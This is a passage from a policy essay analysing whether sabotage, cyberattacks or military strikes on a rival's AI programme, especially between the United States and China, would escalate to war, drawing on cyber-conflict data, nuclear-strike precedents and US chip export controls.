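Stuxnet fits a wider pattern of restraint. Valeriano and Maness (2014), in *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11*, found cyber conflict in only 20 of 126 active rivalries, and on a limited scale. They later worked with Benjamin Jensen and others to expand their data to 433 incidents between 2000 and 2020, as described in the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*. Of these incidents, 61 per cent were espionage, 28 per cent were simple disruption, and 10.7 per cent were attacks that seriously degraded the target's systems. The researchers rated severity from 1 to 10, where 10 means mass death, and gave no incident more than 6.

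Only about 46 of the attacks were seriously degrading, and these are the relevant cases for AI sabotage. Even if none of them led to war, the true risk could be well above zero. If each had carried an independent 6 per cent chance of war, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of no war in 46 attacks. The data are therefore good evidence that cyber operations in general do not cause wars, but much weaker evidence that destructive ones do not. They also suggest that sabotage is a poor way to force a deal, since only 2.8 per cent of incidents won any concession.

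Erica Borghard, who now publishes as Erica Lonergan, and Shawn Lonergan tried to explain the restraint. Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, give four reasons:

1. A government that wants to hit back may have no access to a suitable target, because gaining access takes time and the other side can close it off.
2. The effects of a cyberattack are uncertain and usually limited.
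3. Using a cyber capability has costs of its own, such as revealing a source of intelligence.
4. The damage is rarely bad enough to justify answering with bombs.

Researchers found only two cases in which a state had responded to cyber operations with force, both against non-state groups: an American drone campaign against Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli air strike on Hamas hackers in 2019. They also cite work by Valeriano and colleagues covering 2000 to 2014, which found that rivals mostly responded to mild incidents and kept their responses at about the same level.

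Surveys suggest that the public is part of the reason. On the political science site Good Authority, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider describe an experiment with almost 1,100 Americans recruited through an online labour market. Each participant read about an attack on American infrastructure, and the researchers varied the weapon and the consequences. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 per cent supported air strikes in return for a cyberattack, compared with 55 per cent for a conventional attack and 62 per cent for a nuclear one. In *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans favour a response in kind but are willing to go further as deaths and economic losses mount.

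These results show some reluctance, but 42 per cent support for bombing another country is high. The participants were also imagining an attack, and Kreps and Schneider acknowledge that people may not know how they would feel if a cyberattack really killed thousands. None of these surveys included Chinese citizens. The Chinese government has more control over what its public learns, which may give it more freedom to hold back, although it could also publicise an attack to rally support.

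Erica Lonergan writes on the forum of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that war games, statistics and case studies support the same conclusion as the surveys. Some researchers now think cyber operations can even calm a crisis, because they let leaders respond without killing anyone. A newer paper, *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026), cautions that researchers have rarely measured escalation with clear, reproducible rules. I would be surprised if better measurement revealed an overlooked war caused by cyber operations, but it might show more cases in which they made a dispute worse.

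A more serious problem with relying on this record is that governments choose operations they expect to get away with, so it mostly shows what happens after attacks that the attackers had judged safe. A government desperate to stop superintelligence might be less careful.

### Whether the pattern would hold for AI

Corn and Jensen list several acts of peacetime sabotage besides Black Tom, including a power failure at an Iranian uranium site and possible American interference with North Korean missiles. Barnett and Scher think sabotage has more typically happened in wartime. Either way, there is little precedent for sabotaging a nuclear-armed great power's most valued programme in peacetime. The nearest example on Corn and Jensen's list is doctored software that the United States reportedly let the Soviet Union acquire in the early 1980s. The software is said to have caused a pipeline explosion,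 but historians dispute that the explosion happened.

Borghard and Lonergan accept that a full account of escalation must include the interests at stake. Two of their four reasons to expect restraint also depend on cyberattacks doing limited damage. A campaign limited enough for their theory to apply might delay China's AI development by a few weeks. A campaign that delayed it by a year would do damage that has few precedents, and China's leaders might see it as an attempt to weaken their country permanently.

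The attacker would probably also have to strike repeatedly, because sabotage is more likely to delay a project than to stop it. Each attack gives the victim more evidence that the failures are deliberate and of who is responsible. Suppose that higher stakes and repetition modestly raise each probability in the earlier example: to 80 per cent each for discovery, attribution and irresistible pressure, 70 per cent for damaging retaliation, and 10 per cent for the exchange ending in fighting. The risk of war then rises from 0.7 to 3.6 per cent for one operation, and from 7 to 31 per cent for ten.

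Sabotage may also damage more than its target, since a data centre that trains a new model may serve hospitals or help plan military operations too. Delaney warns that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so an attack on it could seem more aggressive than the attacker intended. AI companies are also working more closely with the armed forces. Gordon Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, cites a report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the US National Security Agency (NSA) to work on offensive cyber operations, "presumably against China and Iran". If Chinese officials believe this, they have a military reason to attack Anthropic's systems, and American officials would have one to retaliate for an attack.

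Finally, the victim may mistake spying for the start of an attack. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* explains that a serious cyberattack usually requires long preparation inside the target's network, which looks much like espionage. An intruder can also change purpose without any visible sign. Leaders who discover an intruder during a crisis might use force because they fear an imminent attack, or because they already wanted to fight and the intrusion persuaded them to act. They might also dismiss the danger as bluster, or take it seriously and hold back for other reasons. The study found evidence for both escalation and restraint, and concluded that nobody can rule out escalation in a crisis between the United States and China. The reassuring data are inconclusive because the two countries had not had a military crisis since developing these capabilities.

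The worst mistake would involve nuclear weapons. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, argues that a state could misread espionage as an attack on its nuclear deterrent and feel pressure to use its weapons before losing them. Malicious software could also spread by accident from ordinary military systems to nuclear ones. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested similar fears in a war game with 580 players. Players who feared that their nuclear command systems were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons. The greater danger came from players who were overconfident in their ability to hack the enemy's systems and so planned more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces.

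The risk of escalation may depend as much on when sabotage happens as on what it targets. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber operations can relieve pressure in calm periods but become destabilising in an acute crisis. If so, the same act of sabotage would be more dangerous during a confrontation over Taiwan than in a quiet year. A saboteur cannot fully control the timing, because the victim may discover the operation months or years after it began.

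### What China could do in return

Borghard and Lonergan's first reason for restraint was that a victim may be unable to hit back when it wants to. US officials believe that China already has a way to do so. *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, an advisory from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, issued with the NSA and the FBI, describes a Chinese hacking group known as Volt Typhoon. The agencies assess that Chinese state hackers are positioning themselves to disrupt or destroy American infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict. Investigators found them mainly in the communications, energy, transport and water sectors, in the continental United States and on Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases (Washington Times, 2026).

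American experts disagree about how much of this access remains. Kristina Walter of the NSA said that the hackers "really failed" to stay hidden, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. In February 2026, however, it quoted Rob Lee, head of the security company Dragos, as saying that there are compromised sites "we will never find". Lee's assessment now looks more accurate, because in October researchers uncovered another network that the group had been using. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group used it to infiltrate hundreds of infrastructure networks, and *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an operation lasting three years.

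China makes a similar accusation. In October 2025, its Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had attacked the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry later cited the case as evidence that the United States was preparing for large-scale destructive operations. If both governments are right, each could retaliate quickly if the other sabotaged its AI.

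So far, the two governments have answered such intrusions with measures well short of force. In August 2026 the United States disrupted hacking platforms belonging to QTFY, a Chinese group that sells its services to the Chinese government, according to *US Disrupts Chinese Hacking Platform Used in Military and Critical Infrastructure Attacks* (Kovacs, 2026). Beijing denied the allegations and complained. This supports the case for restraint. But the intruders had apparently not yet damaged any infrastructure, and *The Cyber Gap* (Ferren, Segal and Doshi) concludes that American efforts at deterrence have not changed China's behaviour.

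China would have reasons not to use its access in response to minor sabotage. If it caused a blackout, American engineers would search for the intruders everywhere, and China might lose an advantage it was saving for a war over Taiwan. After severe sabotage, its leaders might decide to use the access. They might also fear that the Americans were about to find and remove it anyway.

Iran's recent attacks give some idea of this kind of retaliation. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Ferren, 2026) reports that Iran-backed hackers attacked water utilities in at least 12 American states in July 2026, and that some systems lost pressure. The hackers also reportedly shut down a British power plant for four days. These attacks came after air strikes on Iran, so they do not show how a state would respond to covert sabotage alone. China could probably do much more damage. If a blackout caused by China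 killed Americans, the dispute would no longer be only about a failed training run, and the public would be more likely to support escalation, as Leal and Musgrave found.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) identifies ways AI could lower or raise the risk that a cyberattack escalates to military force. If AI makes cyberattacks easier, governments may prefer to retaliate with another cyberattack rather than with missiles. But more attacks also make it more likely that one accidentally does enough harm to provoke a military response, especially if governments let AI agents make some of the decisions. A direct line between Washington and Beijing could help correct such mistakes, but only if the attacker admitted what it had done.

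### Sabotage that the law may allow

Corn and Jensen argue that the United States could sabotage some Chinese AI development without breaking international law, though they stress that they are not recommending it. They consider operations that corrupt the data Chinese developers use to train AI or block their access to it.

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against each other, except with consent, with the Security Council's authorisation, or in self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. Corn and Jensen think corrupting data would be unlikely to count as force. Many lawyers argue that Stuxnet, which broke machines, was a use of force, but no state has officially said so.

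A separate rule forbids a state from coercing another in matters that the other state is entitled to decide for itself. Whether an operation breaks this rule depends more on its intended result than on its technique. If the United States corrupted data to dictate China's choices, that could be illegal coercion, while a narrower operation might not be. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use sabotage to force China to slow down, because the purpose of the attack would be to change China's policy.

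Corn and Jensen also conclude that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack. The United States therefore could not justify sabotage as self-defence. This conflicts with Hendrycks and Khoja's view that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could be an act of war, unless such a bid differs greatly from the research Corn and Jensen had in mind.

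The law may still encourage restraint. If sabotage is not an armed attack, China has no legal right to answer it with military force, and leaders who want to avoid a war can cite the law. But leaders usually judge an act by the danger it poses. International law does not generally prohibit spying, yet Washington treats Volt Typhoon's intrusions as a grave threat. Cuba was entitled to accept Soviet missiles in 1962, and the United States came close to war over them. Beijing also takes a stricter view of the law than Corn and Jensen do, and regards unauthorised intrusion into its networks as a violation of its sovereignty.

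Any legal argument for sabotaging Chinese AI would apply equally to sabotaging American AI. If Washington maintained that secretly corrupting a Chinese company's training data was lawful, it would struggle to object when China did the same to OpenAI or Anthropic. American leaders would probably be furious even if the Chinese operation were legal.

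## Physical attacks on data centres and the record of strikes on nuclear programmes

A government that bombs a data centre gives up the secrecy that often keeps sabotage from escalating. The victim knows at once that it was attacked and usually knows who did it, and the strike has probably killed some of its citizens. In September 2026, news outlets in several countries reported that an American security expert wanted the United States to consider such strikes against China.

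The expert was Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He had just written *Superpowers and AGI* for CNAS, published on 27 August 2026. It assumes AGI exists or is imminent and considers how the two governments might behave before and after one of them has it.

### What Stokes proposed and how the press reported it

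CNAS makes nine recommendations to American policymakers, and bombing is not among them. The one behind the headlines is to hold a scenario exercise, in which officials play through an invented crisis, to explore when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI. Two others are to create diplomatic channels on AI with China and to prepare to copy or steal Chinese AGI technology if China gets it first.

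Stokes does discuss bombing elsewhere in the report, as one option for a country whose rival has AGI or is about to get it. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He called strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*. He still wanted the government to consider strikes, including preventive ones before China had AGI.

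At an online event on 3 September, Stokes went a little further. He said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions, according to *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site 观察者网 that drew on the *South China Morning Post*. This is a step closer to planning an attack than holding an exercise, where players can decide never to attack, but it is still not advice to go ahead.

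Some headlines dropped these distinctions. The Star's headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), was fair. A week later, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) left out "consider". So did the German site WinFuture, whose headline (*Irrer Vorschlag*, 2026) described a crazy proposal that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centres. CNAS's own newsletter, *Sharper* (2026), had introduced the report as a study of the choices and risks facing both sides, and did not mention strikes.

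The reaction in China was hostile. 观察者网 acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a government decision, but argued that open talk of bombing Chinese data centres still worsens the atmosphere. Chinese state media likened the idea to terrorism, according to WinFuture. Stokes also had American critics, including the arms analyst William Hartung, who said that striking data centres over how China might or might not use them in future would be extremely reckless.

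The Chinese government has analysts who can read the original, so the headlines alone probably did not mislead its leaders about American policy. But the original is also worrying for them, because in it a former White House official wants American spies to work out what would justify an attack on China.

Some of Stokes's other conclusions weaken the case for a strike. He argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail, and that AGI is not the main goal of China's AI community. He also warns that AGI's arrival may be neither a distinct event nor observable. There might then be no clear moment to strike, and there might be time to respond in other ways after AGI arrives. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* likewise expects the military advantages of being first to be smaller than people assume,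 because armed forces adapt under pressure and great powers are hard to defeat decisively. Stokes wants officials to name the targets, choose the weapons and estimate the risk of general war, and doing so might well make them less willing to attack.

### When states have attacked nuclear programmes

No state is known to have bombed another to stop it from developing AI. The nearest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, which governments have carried out to keep a rival from becoming more dangerous.

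In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected all the cases they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann later counted more than a dozen actual attacks since 1941. Only a handful took place outside an ongoing war.

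In the statistical analysis, a state was more likely to attack or consider attacking if:

- it had fought the target before;
- the target's government was highly autocratic;
- the two had very different foreign policy interests.

In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran the part of Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis on earlier fighting, using the original data and code, and got the same result. This confirms the calculation but doesn't show that a different method would produce the same finding.

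All three conditions hold for an American attack on China, which fought the United States in Korea from 1950 to 1953. The second does not hold for a Chinese attack on the United States, because the United States is a democracy. Every country in Fuhrmann's survey that was attacked before it had nuclear weapons was undemocratic, although several democracies had built or considered building the bomb. He suggests that legislatures and courts restrain democratic leaders, so other states fear their weapons less. China's leaders may doubt that Congress would restrain an American president.

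Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred attackers. However, none of the targets in their data could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The data also combine attacks with plans that leaders seriously considered and then dropped. Fear of retaliation might stop a government from carrying out a plan even if it doesn't stop the government from drawing one up.

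Individual cases in Fuhrmann's survey support this. The United States held back from bombing North Korea in 1994 partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe. Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, partly for fear of condemnation abroad. Pakistan was considering attacks on Indian nuclear sites at the time, and Fuhrmann thinks an Indian raid would quite possibly have led to war. The two countries later agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those installations every January.

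The survey includes only one actual attack on the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed state. In 1991 Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, the centre of Israel's nuclear programme, and missed by a long way. Iraq was already under heavy bombardment by the United States and its allies, so it had less to lose than China or the United States would have in peacetime.

### What the attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran achieved

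Even a single vital site can be hard to put out of action. During the Second World War the Allies believed that a heavy water plant in Norway was the main bottleneck in Germany's nuclear programme. A British commando raid failed in 1942. In November 1943 aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant but set production back by only a few months. When Germany tried to move the remaining heavy water in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

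In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad, in one raid. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and international inspectors monitored it. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq, which was at war with Iran, did not retaliate.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, argued in her 2011 article *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid had mixed effects on Iraq's pursuit of the bomb. Iraq had to take a slower technical route, but the attack also led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme where there had been only an ambiguous one. The programme was inefficient, but it had brought Iraq close to a nuclear weapon by 1991. American bombers missed some of Iraq's nuclear sites that year because, as Fuhrmann notes, Washington did not know where they were or even that they existed. A lost war and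 years of intrusive inspections did more to disarm Iraq than the raid had.

Some defenders of the raid reply that Saddam would have sought the bomb anyway and might have got it sooner with Osirak intact. There is no way to test this claim. On both accounts, however, the attack delayed Iraq's nuclear progress and left its scientists working in secret.

The attack on Syria in September 2007 is the clearest success. Israel bombed a reactor at al Kibar that Syria was building with North Korean help and had not yet switched on. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to hide what had stood there, and did not retaliate. Few foreign leaders complained. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018, so Syria could pretend that little had happened. President George W. Bush had turned down an Israeli request for the United States to bomb the site. According to his memoir, the mission would have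 been militarily simple, but an attack without warning or public justification would have caused "severe blowback".

Iran was much harder to stop, because it had built several sites, one under a mountain at Fordow. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities and killing its scientists and commanders. Nine days later American B-2 bombers hit Fordow and Natanz, and submarine-launched missiles hit a site at Isfahan. Iran then fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar, but gave enough warning that nobody there died. A ceasefire followed within a day. The fighting had killed about a thousand people in Iran, by its government's count, and around thirty in Israel.

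An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the bombing had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon soon claimed one to two years. The bombing destroyed much of the equipment, but it also made what remained harder to track, because Iran then restricted international inspections and inspectors could no longer verify the whereabouts of roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

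The limited exchange did not settle the dispute. By March 2026 the United States and Iran were at war, and in early September Iran said it was still firing missiles and drones at American bases. The war had causes beyond the nuclear programme, so the 2025 strikes may not have made it more likely. Even so, the ceasefire was not proof that such attacks stay small.

### Why China's nuclear programme escaped attack

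The United States and the Soviet Union each considered attacking China's nuclear programme but decided against it, for reasons that only partly apply to AI.

President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. His officials discussed sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland and even, according to Fuhrmann, attacking Chinese nuclear facilities with small nuclear weapons. In July 1963 an American envoy in Moscow sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who was not interested in helping. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one the next month.

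The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed this debate from government records in a 2000 article. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify a dangerous and politically damaging attack. He also warned that bombing might only delay the programme and that the United States might not know all the targets. This last worry was justified, as American intelligence in August 1964 thought a test was unlikely before the end of the year and expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium. China tested a uranium bomb that October.

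Robert Johnson's argument about the targets applies at least as well to AI, but his argument about the balance of power may not persuade a president who expects superintelligence to give China permanent dominance. American leaders in 1964 could accept being wrong about the timing because they did not think a few Chinese bombs would decide their country's future.

The Soviet case is closer in one respect, since China already had nuclear weapons. Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in a border river in March 1969. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear facilities. Historians still argue over whether Soviet leaders were planning an attack or only trying to scare Beijing into negotiating. American officials made clear that they would oppose a strike. A strike also risked a long land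 war against an enormous country, and it might not have destroyed every Chinese bomb. China agreed to talks, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

China's leaders nevertheless took the threat seriously. In October, just before the talks opened, many of them left Beijing in case the Soviet Union attacked, and the armed forces, reportedly including the nuclear missile units, went on alert. The threat to bomb China's most valued programme therefore made nuclear war more likely for a time, even though the Soviet Union never carried it out. China had few ways of delivering a bomb in 1969, whereas its missiles can now reach every large American city.

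### How far data centres resemble reactors

The nuclear record suggests that strikes work best against a single vulnerable bottleneck in a country with little ability to retaliate, and China's AI programme is very different from such a target.

| Feature | Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 | Iran in 2025 | China's AI programme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targets | One reactor each | Several sites, one deep underground | Hundreds, including data centres, chip factories and power plants |
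| What survives an attack | Scientists and their knowledge | Scientists, knowledge and probably much of the enriched uranium | Researchers, methods and copies of the models |
| Civilian use | Iraq's reactor was officially for peaceful research | Some facilities were civilian | Many data centres serve businesses and the public |
| Power to retaliate | Little | Missiles, drones and allied militias | Large conventional forces, cyberattacks and about 600 nuclear warheads |

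An attacker would not have to hit everything. Frontier training needs many advanced chips close together, and a few large sites may hold a big share of them. Suppose an attack destroys a fraction f of China's compute, and China replaces it at a steady rate over T months. If research slows in proportion to the missing compute, the average shortfall over that time is f/2, and the delay is

fT/2.

If the attack destroys half of China's compute and rebuilding takes 18 months, China loses four and a half months. If chip controls stretch the rebuilding to three years, it loses nine months. To delay China by two years, the attacker would have to destroy all of its compute and prevent a full recovery for four years. A delay of several months would still matter while the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about that much, but the United States would be risking war with a nuclear power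 to gain it.

China could reduce the delay by taking compute away from ordinary customers, so an attack could mainly hurt civilians. Suppose research uses 40 per cent of the country's AI chips and customers use the other 60. If an attack destroyed half of all the chips, the government could still give research as many as before, leaving customers with 10 per cent of the original total. Research could continue at the same pace, while hospitals, banks and other users would lose five-sixths of their supply. In practice some research would suffer, because chips scattered over many small sites are less useful for a large training run.

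An attack on Chinese data centres would also be hard to time. The attacks on Osirak and al Kibar avoided this problem because neither reactor was producing material for bombs. If the United States waited until China had AGI, it might be too late, because engineers could have copied the model to many places, and any surviving data centre with enough chips could run it. If it attacked much earlier, it would be acting on a forecast. Fuhrmann notes that a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions specifically prohibits attacks on nuclear plants. Data centres have no such specific protection, but the general protection of civilian property covers them unless they serve a military purpose.

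Frelinger and Mueller want to make strikes on AI less attractive, much as nuclear powers protected their forces during the Cold War so that an enemy could not hope to disarm them in a single attack. Spreading chips over many sites would help, but it would also make AI programmes harder to inspect. A country that thinks it is in a race might also be reluctant to spread out its chips because the sites would be slower.

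### Data centres in the war with Iran

Data centres have already been attacked in wartime. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. It was fighting the United States at the time, so the bombing was not an attempt to stop American AI development. The fighting went on for months afterwards. Because the war had started before these attacks, they provide little evidence of how Washington would respond to an attack on a data centre in peacetime.

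But they do suggest that an enemy can hit American companies' computers without attacking American soil. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm their rivals. As American companies build larger ones in the Gulf, China might see them as safer targets than those in Texas or Virginia. The United States might prefer to hit the compute that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia. Either country would probably expect a milder response than to an attack on the other's territory, but would also draw a third country into the conflict.

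The war has also left the United States less prepared for a larger one. Another CNAS report, *Munitions Procurement and the Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget*, describes a tremendous toll on American munitions, including more than half of the high-end missile interceptors. American bases in Japan and Guam would need such interceptors if China answered an attack on its data centres with missiles. A shortage ought to make Washington more cautious, but it could also encourage Beijing to retaliate if Chinese leaders thought the United States would run out of interceptors.

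### How a conventional strike could lead to nuclear war

China could fight back against a raid on its data centres even if it knew the attack was not nuclear. If it fired on American ships, aircraft or bases, the two countries would be at war. Chinese commanders might also think the United States was trying to destroy China's nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Planning for the Unthinkable* (2025) lists China's nuclear build-up among the reasons for renewed debate about how nuclear-armed states would use their weapons and against which targets.

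Commanders could make this mistake in several ways:

1. The flight path could be ambiguous. China has encouraged companies to build data centres inland, including in Inner Mongolia and Gansu. It has also built large fields of missile silos in both regions. A radar operator who saw missiles heading there might not know which they were meant to hit.
2. The aircraft could carry either kind of weapon. The B-2 bombers that attacked Iran with conventional bombs in 2025 can also drop nuclear ones.
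3. The attacker would probably hit more than data centres. To get bombers safely inland, the United States might destroy radars, air defences and communications that China also needs to protect or command its nuclear forces.
4. The fighting could spread to missile units. If China retaliated with missiles, American forces would hunt for the launchers. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so they might destroy nuclear weapons without intending to.

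Chinese leaders would also not know whether more strikes would follow the first wave. If they believed they were about to lose their nuclear forces, they might disperse them, put them on alert or, at worst, use them. American satellites would detect the preparations, and Washington might take them for the start of a nuclear attack.

*Would China Go Nuclear?*, a 2017 article by the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, described how an ordinary American air campaign in a war over Taiwan could create this kind of pressure. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel found in *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019) that Chinese strategists were fairly sure a conventional war with the United States would not turn nuclear. That confidence makes panic in Beijing less likely, but it could also lead Chinese commanders to take risks that alarm Washington.

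Recent wars are somewhat reassuring, because they show that a nuclear-armed state can suffer serious attacks on its territory without using nuclear weapons. In May 2025 India bombed targets in Pakistan, including air bases, and Pakistan struck back, but the two nuclear-armed states agreed to a ceasefire after four days. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged Russian bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike, even though its nuclear doctrine had reserved the right to respond to attacks on important nuclear sites.

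Neither case shows that a raid on China would stay limited. The exchange between India and Pakistan was a war in the sense used here, and it ended partly because outside powers, including the United States, pressed both sides to stop. No outside power has that much influence over both Washington and Beijing. Ukraine had already been fighting Russia for more than three years when it launched the drones, and Russia could tell that they were not carrying nuclear weapons.

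The United States could reduce the risk of China misreading the attack by telling it, while the missiles were in flight, that they were conventional and aimed only at data centres. Iran's warning before its attack on the base in Qatar helped both sides stop. But an early warning would give China time to prepare its air defences and copy its models elsewhere, and a late one might arrive after Chinese commanders had begun to react. China would also have to trust the message even though it came from the government attacking it.

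A Chinese attack on data centres in the continental United States could be even easier to mistake for a nuclear attack, because nearly all the Chinese missiles that can fly that far are built to carry nuclear warheads. China would therefore have strong reasons to use other weapons, such as cruise missiles from a submarine or drones hidden near the target. Ukraine launched drones from trucks inside Russia, and Israel launched some from inside Iran in June 2025. A small drone is unlikely to be mistaken for a nuclear missile. There could also be some doubt about who sent it, so a drone attack might tempt a government that would never order an open air raid.

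## Chip restrictions, the 1941 oil embargo and Taiwan

The United States has openly tried to slow Chinese AI since October 2022 by withholding advanced chips, and so far neither country has used force over it. These four years are the most direct evidence on whether economic disruption leads to war. Critics of the chip controls point to 1941, when the United States cut off Japan's oil in July and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims as its own and which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

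### Four years of chip controls

American controls have become tighter overall, with some reversals on the way.

| Date | What the US government did | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them | Nvidia designed weaker chips for China, including the H800 |
| October and November 2023 | Restricted the weaker chips too, and required licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries | Chinese companies made more use of chips rented abroad |
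| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have licensed advanced chips worldwide and controlled some model weights | The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule |
| January 2026 | Let companies apply, case by case, to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 | Chinese developers gained a possible legal source of better chips |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent a lot of compute to Chinese companies | Chinese developers expected delays |

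The first controls made AI development in China more expensive and less predictable, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). But DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the 2023 rules. Those rules also had gaps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that chip controls work only if officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when a middleman diverts it through a third country, and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent machines. The controls give officials no way to do any of this.

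The United States has also changed its policy on how many chips can be sold to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reports that in January 2026 officials stopped presuming they would refuse licences for H200-class chips. Sellers still had to certify that the United States had enough of the chips and have an independent laboratory test them. In May 2026 the government reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies abroad had needed a licence since 2023. Quartz (2026) reports that the reminder followed questions over whether Chinese firms' subsidiaries, in countries such as Malaysia, had obtained Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips without a licence.

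For a time the controls also covered finished models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a government letter that required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence once a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier developer uses. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.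 The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials think traders divert chips from there to China.

### How much the controls have slowed Chinese AI

Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if the United States had kept selling chips freely, so the best evidence that the controls matter comes from Chinese companies. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites executives at leading Chinese labs who say the shortage of compute is a main constraint and blame the controls for it. One, at a large cloud company, called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic competes with these labs and wants tighter controls, but the executives' statements are more believable because they contradict the Chinese government's line that the controls are futile.

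The size of the chip gap between the United States and China is uncertain. In Senate testimony, Anthropic's head of national security put the best American-designed chips at about four times the capability of China's best, and American production at probably a hundred times China's (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Together, these figures imply that American designers have about 400 times as much computing power. Anthropic also cites an estimate, based on Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, which implies a ratio of 25. The two comparisons cover different years and companies, but a sixteenfold difference suggests that outsiders do not know China's output well.

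The November 2026 rule may cause the first clear delays. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If each release still brought six months of progress, Moonshot would fall another six months behind each year. Zhipu (Z.AI) missed its planned November release of a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and the rule could delay the release into 2027.

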